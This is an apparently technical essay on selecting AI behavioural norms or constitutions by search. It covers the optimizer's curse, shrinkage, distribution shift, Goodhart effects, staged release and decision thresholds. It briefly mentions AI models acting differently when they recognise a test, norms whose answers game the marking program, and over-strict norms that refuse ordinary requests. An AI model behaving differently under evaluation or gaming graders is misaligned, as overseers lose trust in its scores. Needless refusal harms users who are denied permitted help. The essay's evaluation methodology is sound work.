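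More past data would hardly help. With unlimited past situations, the developer could find the norm that is truly best on them, which passes 85.0%. But only half of its 5-point lead would carry over to actual use, where it would pass 78.5%. The best norm in actual use would pass about 81%. If the errors are independent, scoring every norm on about 150 situations from actual use would produce as good a choice as scoring them on unlimited past situations.

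A held-out set of past situations can show only how much the chosen norm's score was overstated. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026), rewritten prompts gained an average of 7.9 points on the validation questions that guided the search and 5.2 on test questions of the same kind. The 2.7-point difference is the overstatement, but the test couldn't show how much of the 5.2-point gain would last if users asked different kinds of questions.

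A developer who can score all the candidates on new situations can estimate the slope by plotting the new scores against the selection scores. In the example, this plot has a slope of 0.25 instead of 0.5, because the selection scores contain luck. That is the right slope to apply to the winner's raw lead of 7.1 points, which shrinks to 1.8. But even with 400 new situations per norm, the estimated slope has a margin of error of about 0.2, so the developer could barely distinguish a lead that shrinks to a quarter from one that disappears.

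### A constitution that went from best to worst

In *Internal vs. External*, Niranjani, Kumar and Tan (2026) tested what happens to a constitution when the incentives change. They took the automatic search that Kumar and colleagues had developed for the grid game and applied it mainly to a public goods game. Six language-model agents each receive 10 tokens a round and decide how many to put into a shared pool. The game multiplies the pool by a fixed number and divides it equally among the remaining players. Agents can also spend tokens to punish one another, and each token spent takes 3 tokens from the target. Every ten rounds, the game removes the poorest player.

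With a multiplier of 1.5, the group is richest if everyone contributes everything, though each player gains by holding back. With a multiplier of 0.75, every contributed token loses a quarter of its value, so the group is richest if nobody contributes.

The researchers compared three arrangements. In one, the agents had no constitution. In another, they proposed rules and voted on them every ten rounds. In the third, they followed a constitution that the search had found at a multiplier of 1.5, which told them to contribute 10 tokens every round, announce this to the others, and spend one token to punish anyone who contributed less. The table gives the average score over ten games, with the players' average wealth in tokens in brackets:

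| Multiplier | No constitution | Rules the agents voted on | Evolved constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.332 (284) | 0.380 (338) | 0.470 (444) |
| 1.0 | 0.422 (261) | 0.465 (292) | 0.475 (300) |
| 0.75 | 0.513 (251) | 0.536 (263) | 0.477 (226) |

The evolved constitution fell from best to worst because the alternatives' scores rose while its own hardly changed. Its score was stable because of how the study measures productivity. The main text describes productivity as use of the pool, but the published scores fit the appendix, which defines it as the players' average wealth divided by what they would have if everyone always contributed everything at the same multiplier. Full contribution therefore scores the same at any multiplier. Its productivity is 0.75 instead of 1 because players stop earning once the game removes them, and survival adds 0.1, so its total score is $0.5\times0.75+0.1=0.475$.

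The token figures calculated from the published productivity scores are easier to interpret. Players became poorer under all three arrangements, and under the evolved constitution they lost about half their wealth. The average across the three arrangements fell by 109 tokens. The evolved constitution went from 89 tokens above that average to 21 below it, so half of its 218-token fall matched the average decline and the rest was the loss of its advantage.

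More games of the original kind would have given no warning. The constitution averaged 0.472 in one set of ten games at a multiplier of 1.5 and 0.470 in a second set.

Part of the evolved constitution's advantage survived. With a multiplier of 1, contributions can't change the group's total wealth, yet agents without a constitution ended up 39 tokens poorer than those with the evolved one. Niranjani and colleagues report no punishment in any of these games, but the scores closely fit each player spending about 10 tokens on punishing others and losing about 29 to being punished. The evolved constitution seems to have prevented this, although it includes a rule for punishing. At a multiplier of 0.75, preventing punishment would have saved each player up to 49 tokens, while contributing everything cost 75.

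The result at 0.75 is strong evidence that this constitution had become harmful. It scored worse than no constitution ($p=0.003$) and much worse than the voted rules. The advantage of voted rules over none is less certain there ($p=0.037$). The comparison also favored the voted rules, because the agents wrote them during each game, knowing the multiplier. Voted rules written at 1.5 and then fixed might have failed too. Niranjani and colleagues suggest combining the two methods by evolving a constitution first and then letting the agents amend it. A simpler repair would be a rule that agents contribute everything if the multiplier is above 1 and nothing otherwise.

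### Do rankings carry over?

Image models' ranking on familiar data often holds on new data. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and plotted their accuracy on familiar data against their accuracy on changed data, with both scales stretched near 0% and 100%. In many cases the points lay almost exactly on a line. For models trained on satellite images from 2002 to 2013 and tested on images from 2016 to 2018, the line explained 98.4% of the variation, even though the new score counted only each model's accuracy in its worst region.

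The pattern had clear exceptions. Among models that detected tumours with 95% accuracy in tissue from familiar hospitals, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. Adding simple random noise to pictures of everyday objects also broke the pattern, and the line explained only 44% of the variation.

Miller and colleagues proved that a nearly straight line appears in a simple model with normally distributed data if the data shift in a random direction unrelated to the models being compared. The line can disappear if someone who knows the models chooses the direction. Users who look for loopholes in a published constitution are making this kind of choice.

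Even a nearly perfect line may not help much in choosing among finalists with similar scores. Suppose the models' accuracies have a standard deviation of 10 points and the line explains 98% of the variation on new data. A typical model is 1.4 points off the line. That error matters little when models differ by 10 points, but it would lower the correlation to about 0.8 among norms with a spread of 2 points.

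#### Exceptions hidden in the average

In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that a strong overall correlation can hide a large group of cases in which models that do better on familiar data do worse. They trained 1,800 models to spot abnormal chest X-rays and tested them on 71,433 images from another hospital system. Accuracy on the familiar images correlated with accuracy on the new ones at 0.86. But on a subset of 55,000 new images the correlation was −0.60, so the positive trend came from the other 16,000. According to MIT's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, some of the best models at one hospital were the worst on up to 75% of patients at another.

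A program searched for these subsets, so they are worst cases, and real use may not resemble any of them. They aren't flukes, because Salaudeen and colleagues used one group of models to find each subset and another to measure the correlation, and random subsets showed the usual positive trend. The harmful subset contained about half the examples in a dataset of online comments that models had to classify as toxic or not, but 6% of those in a dataset of drawings and photographs.

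Errors in marking can also reverse a ranking. In *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024), models learned to read digits whose colour usually matched the right answer. When few labels were wrong, models that did better on familiar digits also did better after the colours became less reliable. When many labels were wrong, better scores on familiar digits went with worse scores after that change, unless training stopped before the models had fitted the errors. A search over norms could have the same problem if the standard used to score them contains mistakes and a norm's long list of exceptions fits those mistakes.

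#### Prompts and instructions

Choosing a prompt is closer to choosing a norm, and studies of prompts have had mixed results. In *TextReg*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) took prompts that several search programs had written for three reasoning and arithmetic tasks and tested them on harder or related tasks, with four other models. On one of these models, Phi-3.5-Mini, prompts from the program REVOLVE did worse on all six tasks than a plain request to think step by step. On a puzzle about the order of seven objects, REVOLVE's prompts scored 38.7% and the plain request scored 50.5%. Across all four models, REVOLVE's prompts beat the plain request in ten comparisons, tied in two and lost in twelve.

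Fu and colleagues blame long prompts full of narrow rules. For a counting task, "When the input mentions tomatoes, count them as vegetables, not fruits" is narrow, while an instruction to list every item before counting applies to any input. Their own program removes narrow rules during the search, and its prompts did better on new tasks in most comparisons. Since the tasks and models changed together, the results don't show how much each change contributed.

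Changing the model alone can erase an optimized prompt's advantage. *APO-DD* (2026) optimized prompts for sorting mixed-up chat messages into separate conversations, using the model Qwen3.5-9B, and then ran them on Gemma-4-12B. The rewritten task instructions mostly still beat the originals. The optimized ways of presenting the chat had consistently helped the first model, but mostly did worse than the original presentation on the second. A developer who replaces the AI model should therefore compare the norms again.

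In some searches, luck accounts for most of the shortfall. Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, rewrote the instructions of an AI that researches questions and cites its sources. The average reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by 0.202 on the 24 tasks used to choose between versions, by 0.112 on 96 fresh questions about topics from the training tasks, and by 0.079 on 500 tasks about new topics. The drop from 0.112 to 0.079 is about one standard error for a sample of 96 questions, so the new topics may have made no difference.

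AI models also increasingly recognise when a situation is a test, and may behave differently in use. A held-out set can't reveal the difference if the model recognises those situations as tests too. The difference adds to the common fall if it is the same under every norm, but it can change the ranking if it is larger under some norms.

### When searching harder lowers the value in use

If the slope in the formula is positive, a wider search finds, on average, a norm that does better in use. But the formula assumes a straight-line relationship and bell-curve distributions. When those assumptions don't hold, the norm with the highest score can be a worse choice than one that scores somewhat lower.

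*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several ways in which a measure stops tracking a goal once someone optimizes for it. In the regressional case, the measure equals the goal plus random noise, so selecting for a high measure also selects for noise, as when the winning norm's score overstates its value. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the easiest case to handle, because Bayesian estimates such as shrinkage correct for it. In the extremal case, the search reaches options so unusual that the relationship between measure and goal no longer holds.

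One way this can happen is that the relationship was always curved but looked straight over the usual range. Suppose an evaluation set consists of past complaints about harmful answers, so that stricter norms score higher. A little more strictness also helps in use, but very strict norms refuse ordinary requests. If a norm's true past value is $x$ points above the average, let its deployment value be

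$$76 + x - 0.15x^2$$

per cent. For a norm 1 point above average, the last term is only 0.15, so a developer who tried a few ordinary norms in use would hardly notice it. The deployment value peaks at 77.7%, for norms about 3.3 points above average. The table shows the winner's average pass rate in use, with the same spread and measurement error as before:

| Candidates | Scored on 400 past situations each | Scored on unlimited past situations |
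|---|---|---|
| 10 | 77.1% | 77.5% |
| 100 | 77.3% | 77.1% |
| 1,000 | 77.1% | 76.1% |

In this example, with 1,000 candidates, measuring past performance perfectly makes the choice one point worse than measuring it with noise, because without noise the developer optimizes too hard and reliably finds the strictest norms.

The relationship can also change suddenly, which Manheim and Garrabrant call a change in regime. Their example is an instrument that reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for. Suppose one candidate norm in 200 makes the AI answer in a format that the marking program always passes, although users find these answers no better than average. A search over ten candidates has a 5% chance of including such a norm, compared with 99% for a search over 1,000. If the slope is 0.5 for all other norms, the winner's pass rate in use averages 77.0% with ten candidates and 76.0%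 with 1,000.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) mathematically analyses the effect of optimizing a measure that equals the goal's true value plus an error. With normally distributed errors, optimizing the measure does little harm. But if the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the true values, so that very large errors are common enough compared with very large true values, higher scores go with lower true values among the top scorers.

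A developer can check for such a reversal by testing the winner on new situations alongside a few lower-ranked norms, such as the 10th and 30th out of 100. If the relationship between evaluation score and average performance in new situations is a straight line with a positive slope, the winner should do best on average. If the lower-ranked norms clearly do better, the search has probably gone too far. Reading the winner's text and its answers may then show why.

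### Tests for a change of situations

#### Splitting by date or setting

A random split gives the search and the held-out set the same mixture of situations, so it can't show how a norm's score changes when the situations do. To measure that, a developer can search on older situations and hold out the newest, or hold out every situation from one country, product or group of customers. It is best to hold out a random sample from the older period as well. In the running example, the winner would average 83.5% on that sample and 77.8% on the newest situations, if those resembled the situations in use. The gap of about 5.8 points estimates the effect of the change without the overstatement from selection, because neither set was used in the search.

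This test needs many situations. With 200 in each held-out set, the gap's margin of error is 7.7 points, so the test could easily miss a real gap. The developer should also score the current norm on both sets. If its pass rate falls as much as the winner's, the situations have become harder and going back to the current norm wouldn't help.

When the data is split by setting, the number of settings often matters more than the number of situations. If the winner's lead over the current norm varies between settings with a standard deviation of 2 points, a test in one new setting has a standard error of at least 2 points, even with a million situations. Averaging over five new settings reduces it to about 0.9 points. Splitting existing data can't show the effect of a change that hasn't happened yet.

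#### Scores for the worst group

A developer can also compare norms by their lowest group score, to guard against failures that an average hides. This score is mostly luck when the groups are small. Suppose a norm truly passes 80% of situations on every topic, and the 400 situations cover 20 topics equally. Its worst topic will score about 62% on average. With five topics of 80 situations each, the worst would score about 75%. Choosing the norm whose lowest group score is highest brings back the optimizer's curse, with much noisier scores than the averages.

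*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) reported this problem in image models. Some validation groups had only two examples, so a wide search could find a model that got both right by chance. Group scores on validation data were consistently much too high, and on one set of celebrity photographs they led the researchers to choose the wrong setting.

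The developer also has to know which groups to look at. The chest X-rays on which better models did worse came slightly more often from patients with certain conditions of the lining of the lungs (68% against 61%), but no single label would have identified them. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) finds vulnerable cases without labels by altering every input in the same way and seeing which answers change. Giving those cases more weight in training raised accuracy in the worst group of a bird-recognition test from 57.3% to 80.8%, close to the 85.8% reached with the true group labels. Nobody appears to have tried this with norms, but a developer could rephrase every situation and look closely at those where the outcome changes.

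The AI's own confidence is a poor substitute for such tests. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) studied models for satellite images and found that leaving out the 10% of answers with the lowest confidence improved accuracy on clean images. The benefit disappeared as the images became more distorted, because the models were confident in wrong answers. *ODP-Bench* (2025) tested methods for predicting how well a model will do on new data. These methods failed when the mixture of groups changed and the models had relied on misleading features of those groups.

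#### Deliberately altered situations

A developer can change one feature of each situation and run the norms again. If the feature shouldn't matter, such as the user's name or the order of the details, the outcome should stay the same. When a feature should matter, the right behaviour changes with it, and the developer can check whether the norm adapts. Changing the multiplier in the public goods game was a test of this kind. Ten games per arrangement were enough to expose a failure that any number of games at a multiplier of 1.5 would have missed.

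The result depends on choosing the right feature. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that many popular tests of performance on changed data leave out the changes that do harm, which would make rankings look more stable than they are. In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024), the best methods on one such test did poorly on another. The paper recommends relying on the test most similar to the problem at hand. For norms, a practical way to start is to identify what would have to be true for each rule to be good advice, then write situations in which that condition is false.

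#### Staged release

In a staged release, the developer applies the new norm to a small, random share of users and keeps the current norm for the rest. This tests the norm on real requests, so the AI has no artificial test to recognise. Random assignment matters because situations also change during the release. If the developer gave everyone the new norm and compared this month with last month, they could not separate the norm's effect from the fall common to both norms.

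Estimating the difference between two norms to within 2 points still takes about 3,400 graded conversations for each norm. Even a sample that large would probably not include a serious failure that happens once in 10,000 conversations.

The first users may also differ from later ones, and people need time to discover how to exploit a rule. When AI systems interact, as in the public goods game, a norm can work when a few systems follow it but fail when all of them do. Because a staged release exposes real people to an unproven norm, a developer should begin one only after the norm has passed the other tests.

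## Choosing a norm and reporting the choice

The developer now has three figures for the winning norm: 87.1% on the evaluation set, about 83.5% after shrinkage and perhaps 77.8% in use. Whether to adopt the norm also depends on how good the current one is, how much money and effort a switch would take and what the average leaves out.

### A good choice with a wrong score

Berman and colleagues name two errors in a top score. The *selective* winner's curse is the overstatement, meaning the score minus the true value of the option chosen. The *global* winner's curse is the score minus the true value of the best option available. In the running example they average 3.5 and 2.1 points, respectively. Someone predicting the pass rate needs to correct the selective curse, but someone only picking a norm needs neither correction, because regret depends on which norm is picked and not on its score.

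Correcting for the optimizer's curse can make the choice worse. Suppose one norm is truly 3 points better than another, and each score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2 points. The developer picks the worse norm with probability $\Phi(-3/\sqrt{8})$, or 14%, so the average regret is 0.43 points. If the developer chooses using half the situations and saves the other half to get an unbiased score for the chosen norm, the chance of a wrong choice rises to 23% and the average regret to 0.68 points.

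Berman and colleagues also ran simulations modelled on Optimizely, a platform for website experiments, assuming that 82% of treatments have no effect. Choosing by uncorrected averages gave the lowest regret for every number of treatments from two to ten. When the treatments were close together, the least biased estimate of the winner's value came from cross-fitting, which splits the data once, uses the split in both directions and averages the two results. Uncorrected scores were good enough for estimating that value only when the gap was large, at 0.8 standard deviations of a single outcome. With 50 people per treatment, that gap is four standard errors. The equivalent gap for two norms scored on 400 situations each would be about 11 points, and leading norms are rarely that far apart. A developer should therefore choose using all the scores, if they are equally noisy, and correct the winner's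 score afterwards.

### When to replace the current norm

*A Decision Theoretic Approach to A/B Testing* (2017) starts by assuming that launching a change yields its true effect, which may be negative, and that not launching yields nothing. Under that assumption, the best rule is to adopt a new norm if its posterior mean gain over the current one is positive.

This rule can be turned into a threshold on the measured gain, $g$. Let $\mu$ be the average true gain of proposed norms over the current one, $s$ the spread of those true gains, and $e$ the error in measuring a gain. By the shrinkage formula, the posterior mean gain is positive when

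$$\mu + \frac{s^2}{s^2+e^2}(g-\mu) > 0.$$

Solving for $g$ gives

$$g > \mu - \mu\,\frac{s^2+e^2}{s^2} = -\mu\,\frac{e^2}{s^2}.$$

Adopting whatever scores higher is therefore right only if proposals are, on average, exactly as good as the current norm.

Suppose that most proposals are harmful, with an average true gain of −2 points and a standard deviation of 2 points, so that only 16% are improvements. The developer tests one on 400 fresh situations, and its result differs from the current norm's on 16% of them, which gives a measurement error of 2 points. The expected true gain is positive only if the measured gain exceeds $2\times 4/4 = 2$ points, or eight more passes than the current norm. A proposal with six more passes has a measured gain of 1.5 points but an expected true gain of −0.25.

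With 1,600 situations the threshold falls to 0.5 points, which is again eight passes. The error variance is inversely proportional to the number of situations, so the required number of extra passes stays the same as long as the rate of disagreement does. A larger test makes it easier for a good norm to get those passes.

If the current norm is known to pass 85%, $\mu$ is −5 points, because the 100 candidates average 80%. A candidate scored on 400 situations would then need 90% to replace it, so the winner, with 87.1%, would not.

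When $\mu$ is positive, the threshold is negative, and the rule would adopt some norms that scored worse than the current one. Hu and Tang also required a positive measured gain, because one version of their rule had adopted such rewrites when its estimate of the spread collapsed. Their full formula also handles a current norm whose own score is noisy. Suppose earlier proposals were usually worse than the current norm, but 100 proposals now beat it by 3 points on average. The current norm probably scored low on this set by chance, so the formula gives most weight to each proposal's lead over the other proposals.

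The developer has to estimate $\mu$ and $s$ from earlier proposals, including the rejected ones. Schultzberg and Frånberg (2026), in *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing*, simulated a company that keeps only its significant results. About 20% of its experiments with no real effect produced a false success, compared with about 7% when the company knew the true distribution of effects. Keeping a longer record of only significant results didn't help. They recommend using about 200 past experiments, more than most developers of norms will have. In the example, a spread of 1 point instead of 2 would raise the threshold from eight extra passes to 32, and a spread of 3 points would lower it to about four. If the decision changes within the plausible range of estimates, more testing is probably worth the expense.

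Stricter acceptance rules didn't improve Hu and Tang's searches as a whole, so the threshold is best used only for the final decision about a norm in use.

#### Amazon's change of rule

Kessler (2026), in *Rewarding Noise*, describes a part of Amazon's service that began judging tests by posterior means in 2024. Before that, teams got credit for roughly the raw measured effect, which gave them a reason to run many small, noisy tests. After the change, the number of tests fell by about 15%, the typical standard error fell by over 30%, and launches fell by more than half. Kessler estimates that the total value of testing still rose by about 60%.

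Amazon changed its launch criteria at the same time, so the new scoring rule may not account for all of the improvement, and some of the estimates are imprecise. However, a part of the service that kept raw scoring showed no similar change in precision. The useful lesson for a developer with several teams writing norms is about incentives, because a team rewarded for raw scores can gain more from ten hasty drafts than from one good one.

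### Switching costs and rare failures

A switch may require a new safety review, and it may confuse users who have learned what to expect. If these drawbacks are as bad as 10,000 failed conversations, and the new norm will handle a million conversations before the next revision, the cost is 1 point. With a cost of $c$ points, the threshold becomes

$$g > c + (c-\mu)\,\frac{e^2}{s^2}.$$

In the example with harmful proposals, a drawback worth 1 point raises the threshold from 2 points to 4, because the developer needs evidence of a larger true gain and has to discount that evidence for noise.

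Even a small launch cost can change which decision rule works best. In another simulation by Schultzberg and Frånberg, where 70% of variants had no effect, launching whichever version was ahead worked best only when launching cost almost nothing. Once a launch cost about 2% of a typical real effect, a rule requiring modest evidence did better. *Scalable Decisions using a Bayesian Decision-Theoretic Approach* (2026) also assigns a cost to rolling back and lets the developer weight several measures of success.

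Severe failures need a separate calculation. Suppose a new norm raises the pass rate by 1.5 percentage points, which prevents 15,000 ordinary failures per million conversations. Suppose it also raises the rate of severe failures, such as instructions that get someone hurt, from one in 100,000 to one in 10,000, which adds 90 per million. The switch is worthwhile only if a severe failure is less than about 167 times as bad as an ordinary one, and few people would say that of a serious injury.

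The evaluation set can't reveal such a difference. If a norm has no severe failures in $n$ independent situations, the 95% upper limit on its severe failure rate is about $3/n$. With 400 situations, that limit is 75 in 10,000. Ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 situations with no severe failures. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) found that models with similar benchmark scores can differ by an order of magnitude in how many failures to expect in use. According to *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), even OpenAI's simulation of realistic use becomes less precise when the behaviour is rare enough.

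A developer can learn more from a separate set of dangerous requests. The developer should run each request many times, since *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) found that a model that seems safe may occasionally give a harmful answer, often enough to matter at scale. Another method scores how close the AI came to failing in each situation, then extrapolates from those scores to the worst failures. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) warns that such forecasts tend to be too low when the evaluation set lacks some rare kind of input.

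A norm should have to perform acceptably on dangerous requests to be chosen, because a good average can too easily outweigh poor results on them. *Efficient Multi-objective Prompt Optimization via Pure-exploration Bandits* (2026) describes a search with this kind of condition, for the best prompt among those that satisfy a second criterion.

### Near-ties

In a typical search like the running example, the four highest scores are about 87.1%, 86.1%, 85.5% and 85.1%. No reasonable test could separate these norms, so the developer might prefer to choose among them using criteria the score doesn't measure.

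It is better to decide in advance how much expected loss is acceptable, and treat every norm within that margin as tied, than to treat norms as tied whenever their scores are not significantly different. Two scores with independent errors of 2 points have to differ by about 5.5 points to be significantly different. The expected loss from passing over the winner is the gap in scores multiplied by the shrinkage fraction, here one half, so choosing a norm 5.5 points behind would lower the expected pass rate by about 2.8 points. For the other three leaders, the expected loss is 0.5, 0.8 and 1.0 points. Setting a margin this way resembles "indifference zone selection", which *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (2026) traces to Bechhofer's work in 1954. That method requires the chosen option to be within a set distance of the best one, with a set probability.

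With a margin of 1 point, the developer could choose any of the four. A clear norm is easier to check and correct. A short one costs less to run and has less room for exceptions fitted to the evaluation set. The developer can also show the tied norms, without their scores, to people the AI will affect and ask which they would accept. Performance across settings matters too. In *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (2025), no model was among the best in all ten areas of safety. But scores for single areas are noisy, so only large differences should count.

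A good objection to this is that if clarity and acceptability matter, they should count for every candidate, including a very clear norm that is 3 points behind. That is right in principle, and a developer who can say how many points clarity is worth should add those points to the score. The margin is a crude substitute that limits the combined value of all the unmeasured qualities to 1 point.

Discretion also lets a developer declare a tie and then pick the norm that suits its own interests. Writing down the margin for a tie and the order of the criteria before anyone sees the scores makes this harder. A small panel's opinion is also a noisy measurement, so choosing the panel's favorite of 20 tied norms would bring back the optimizer's curse, though the problem is smaller with four norms.

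### Spending evaluations where they matter

Most of the 40,000 runs in the running example go to norms that never had a chance. The developer can score every norm on a few situations, drop the weakest and score the rest on more. This table compares three plans, with independent errors and each finalist judged on all its situations together:

| Plan | Runs | Top score | Winner's true past value |
|---|---|---|---|
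| 100 norms on 400 situations | 40,000 | 87.1% | 83.5% |
| 100 norms on 100 situations, then the best 30 on 300 more | 19,000 | 87.0% | 83.5% |
| 100 norms on 200 situations, then the best 20 on 1,000 more | 40,000 | 85.7% | 84.3% |

The second plan saves more than half the runs and lowers the winner's expected pass rate by less than a tenth of a point. The third uses the full budget and gains about 0.7 points. It also reduces the overstatement from 3.5 points to 1.4, but it needs 1,200 past situations, so a developer with only 400 can't use it.

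*GAAPO* (2025) describes a program that evolves prompts and can repeatedly halve the set of candidates, but warns that halving may discard good prompts early. In the third plan, the norm that would have won on all 1,200 situations fails to reach the final round about 15% of the time. This does little harm, because another good norm usually takes its place. A first round with very few situations would be riskier. *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* (2026) proposes using the noise in the task to set the number of test items before the search begins.

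The developer should test all norms on the same situations in the first round, in random order, so that no norm advances because it got an easier batch. If the developer wants to use the formula for the overstatement, nobody should write new candidates between rounds. *Explore More, Validate Less* (2026) similarly freezes the pool of prompts before choosing which ones to validate fully. The finalists' scores are still inflated, so the winner needs a held-out test under any of these plans.

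### What to report

A reader needs enough information to repeat the corrections. Here is a report for the running example, assuming that the developer had 800 past situations and that the winner did somewhat worse than expected on the held-out half:

| Item | Running example |
|---|---|
| Norms ever scored, including abandoned drafts | 100, all written before any scoring |
| Number and source of situations | 800 past conversations, chosen at random: 400 in the evaluation set and 400 held out, with outcomes marked by people |
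| Times each set was used | Evaluation set: one round, with no scores by topic. Held-out set: once, for the winner only |
| Selection score | 87.0% (348 of 400) |
| Held-out score | 81.5% (326 of 400), ±3.8 points |
| Shrunken estimate | 83.5%, ±2.8 points, or 82.8%, ±2.2, when combined with the held-out score |
| Expected shift | All norms lose 4 points in use and the winner keeps half its lead, which gives about 77.4% |
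| Grounds for withdrawal | A lower pass rate than the current norm in a randomized trial, a confirmed severe failure that the current norm would have avoided, or a failed retest after a change of AI model |

Suppose long records show that the current norm passes 80%, the same as the average candidate, and that switching is worthwhile only if it gains more than 1 point. The winner's expected gain on past situations is 2.8 points. If half of that lasts in use, the gain is 1.4 points, and the developer should adopt the winner. But the one-half is an assumption, and switching isn't worthwhile if less than about 36% of the gain lasts. The report should state the 36% figure, because a reader who knows the product may have a better idea of how much will last.

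The developer should make the grounds for withdrawal specific enough to act on. For example, it could compare the two norms after 3,400 graded conversations each and withdraw the new one if it scores lower. A new norm that is truly 1.4 points better would then have about a 9% chance of being withdrawn, and one that is 2 points worse would have about a 97% chance. The developer should also set the dates of these checks in advance. When Schultzberg and Frånberg simulated checking after every new observation, a test meant to give a false alarm 5% of the time gave one 30% of the time.

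### Reading a report with gaps

Many announcements contain only a score, but a reader can often put an upper bound on how much it overstates the winner's quality. The winner can't have been luckier than the luckiest candidate, so if nobody reused the evaluation set, the overstatement averages at most $\kappa e$, its average when all candidates are equally good. In the running example, this bound is 5.0 points, compared with an average overstatement of 3.5.

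If the number of candidates isn't reported, the reader can assume a large one, since $\kappa$ grows slowly. The limit is 6.5 points for 1,000 norms and only 9.7 for a million. If the number of situations isn't reported, the reader can work out a minimum from the decimals in the score. A pass rate of 87.1% requires at least 31 situations, although a test that small would have a measurement error of about 7 points.

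It is often easy to check whether luck could explain a claimed improvement. Suppose a developer announces that a new constitution passes 87% of 400 cases, up from a well-established 85% for the old one, but doesn't mention how many drafts it tried. If every draft were exactly as good as the old constitution, the best of five would still score about 87% on average. Without a held-out score, the announcement is weak evidence of any improvement.

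If the report doesn't rule out adaptive reuse, calculation does little to help the reader judge the score, because with 400 situations the bound based on a norm's length is far too loose for a long constitution. The reader then has to ask for a score on situations that weren't used in the search.
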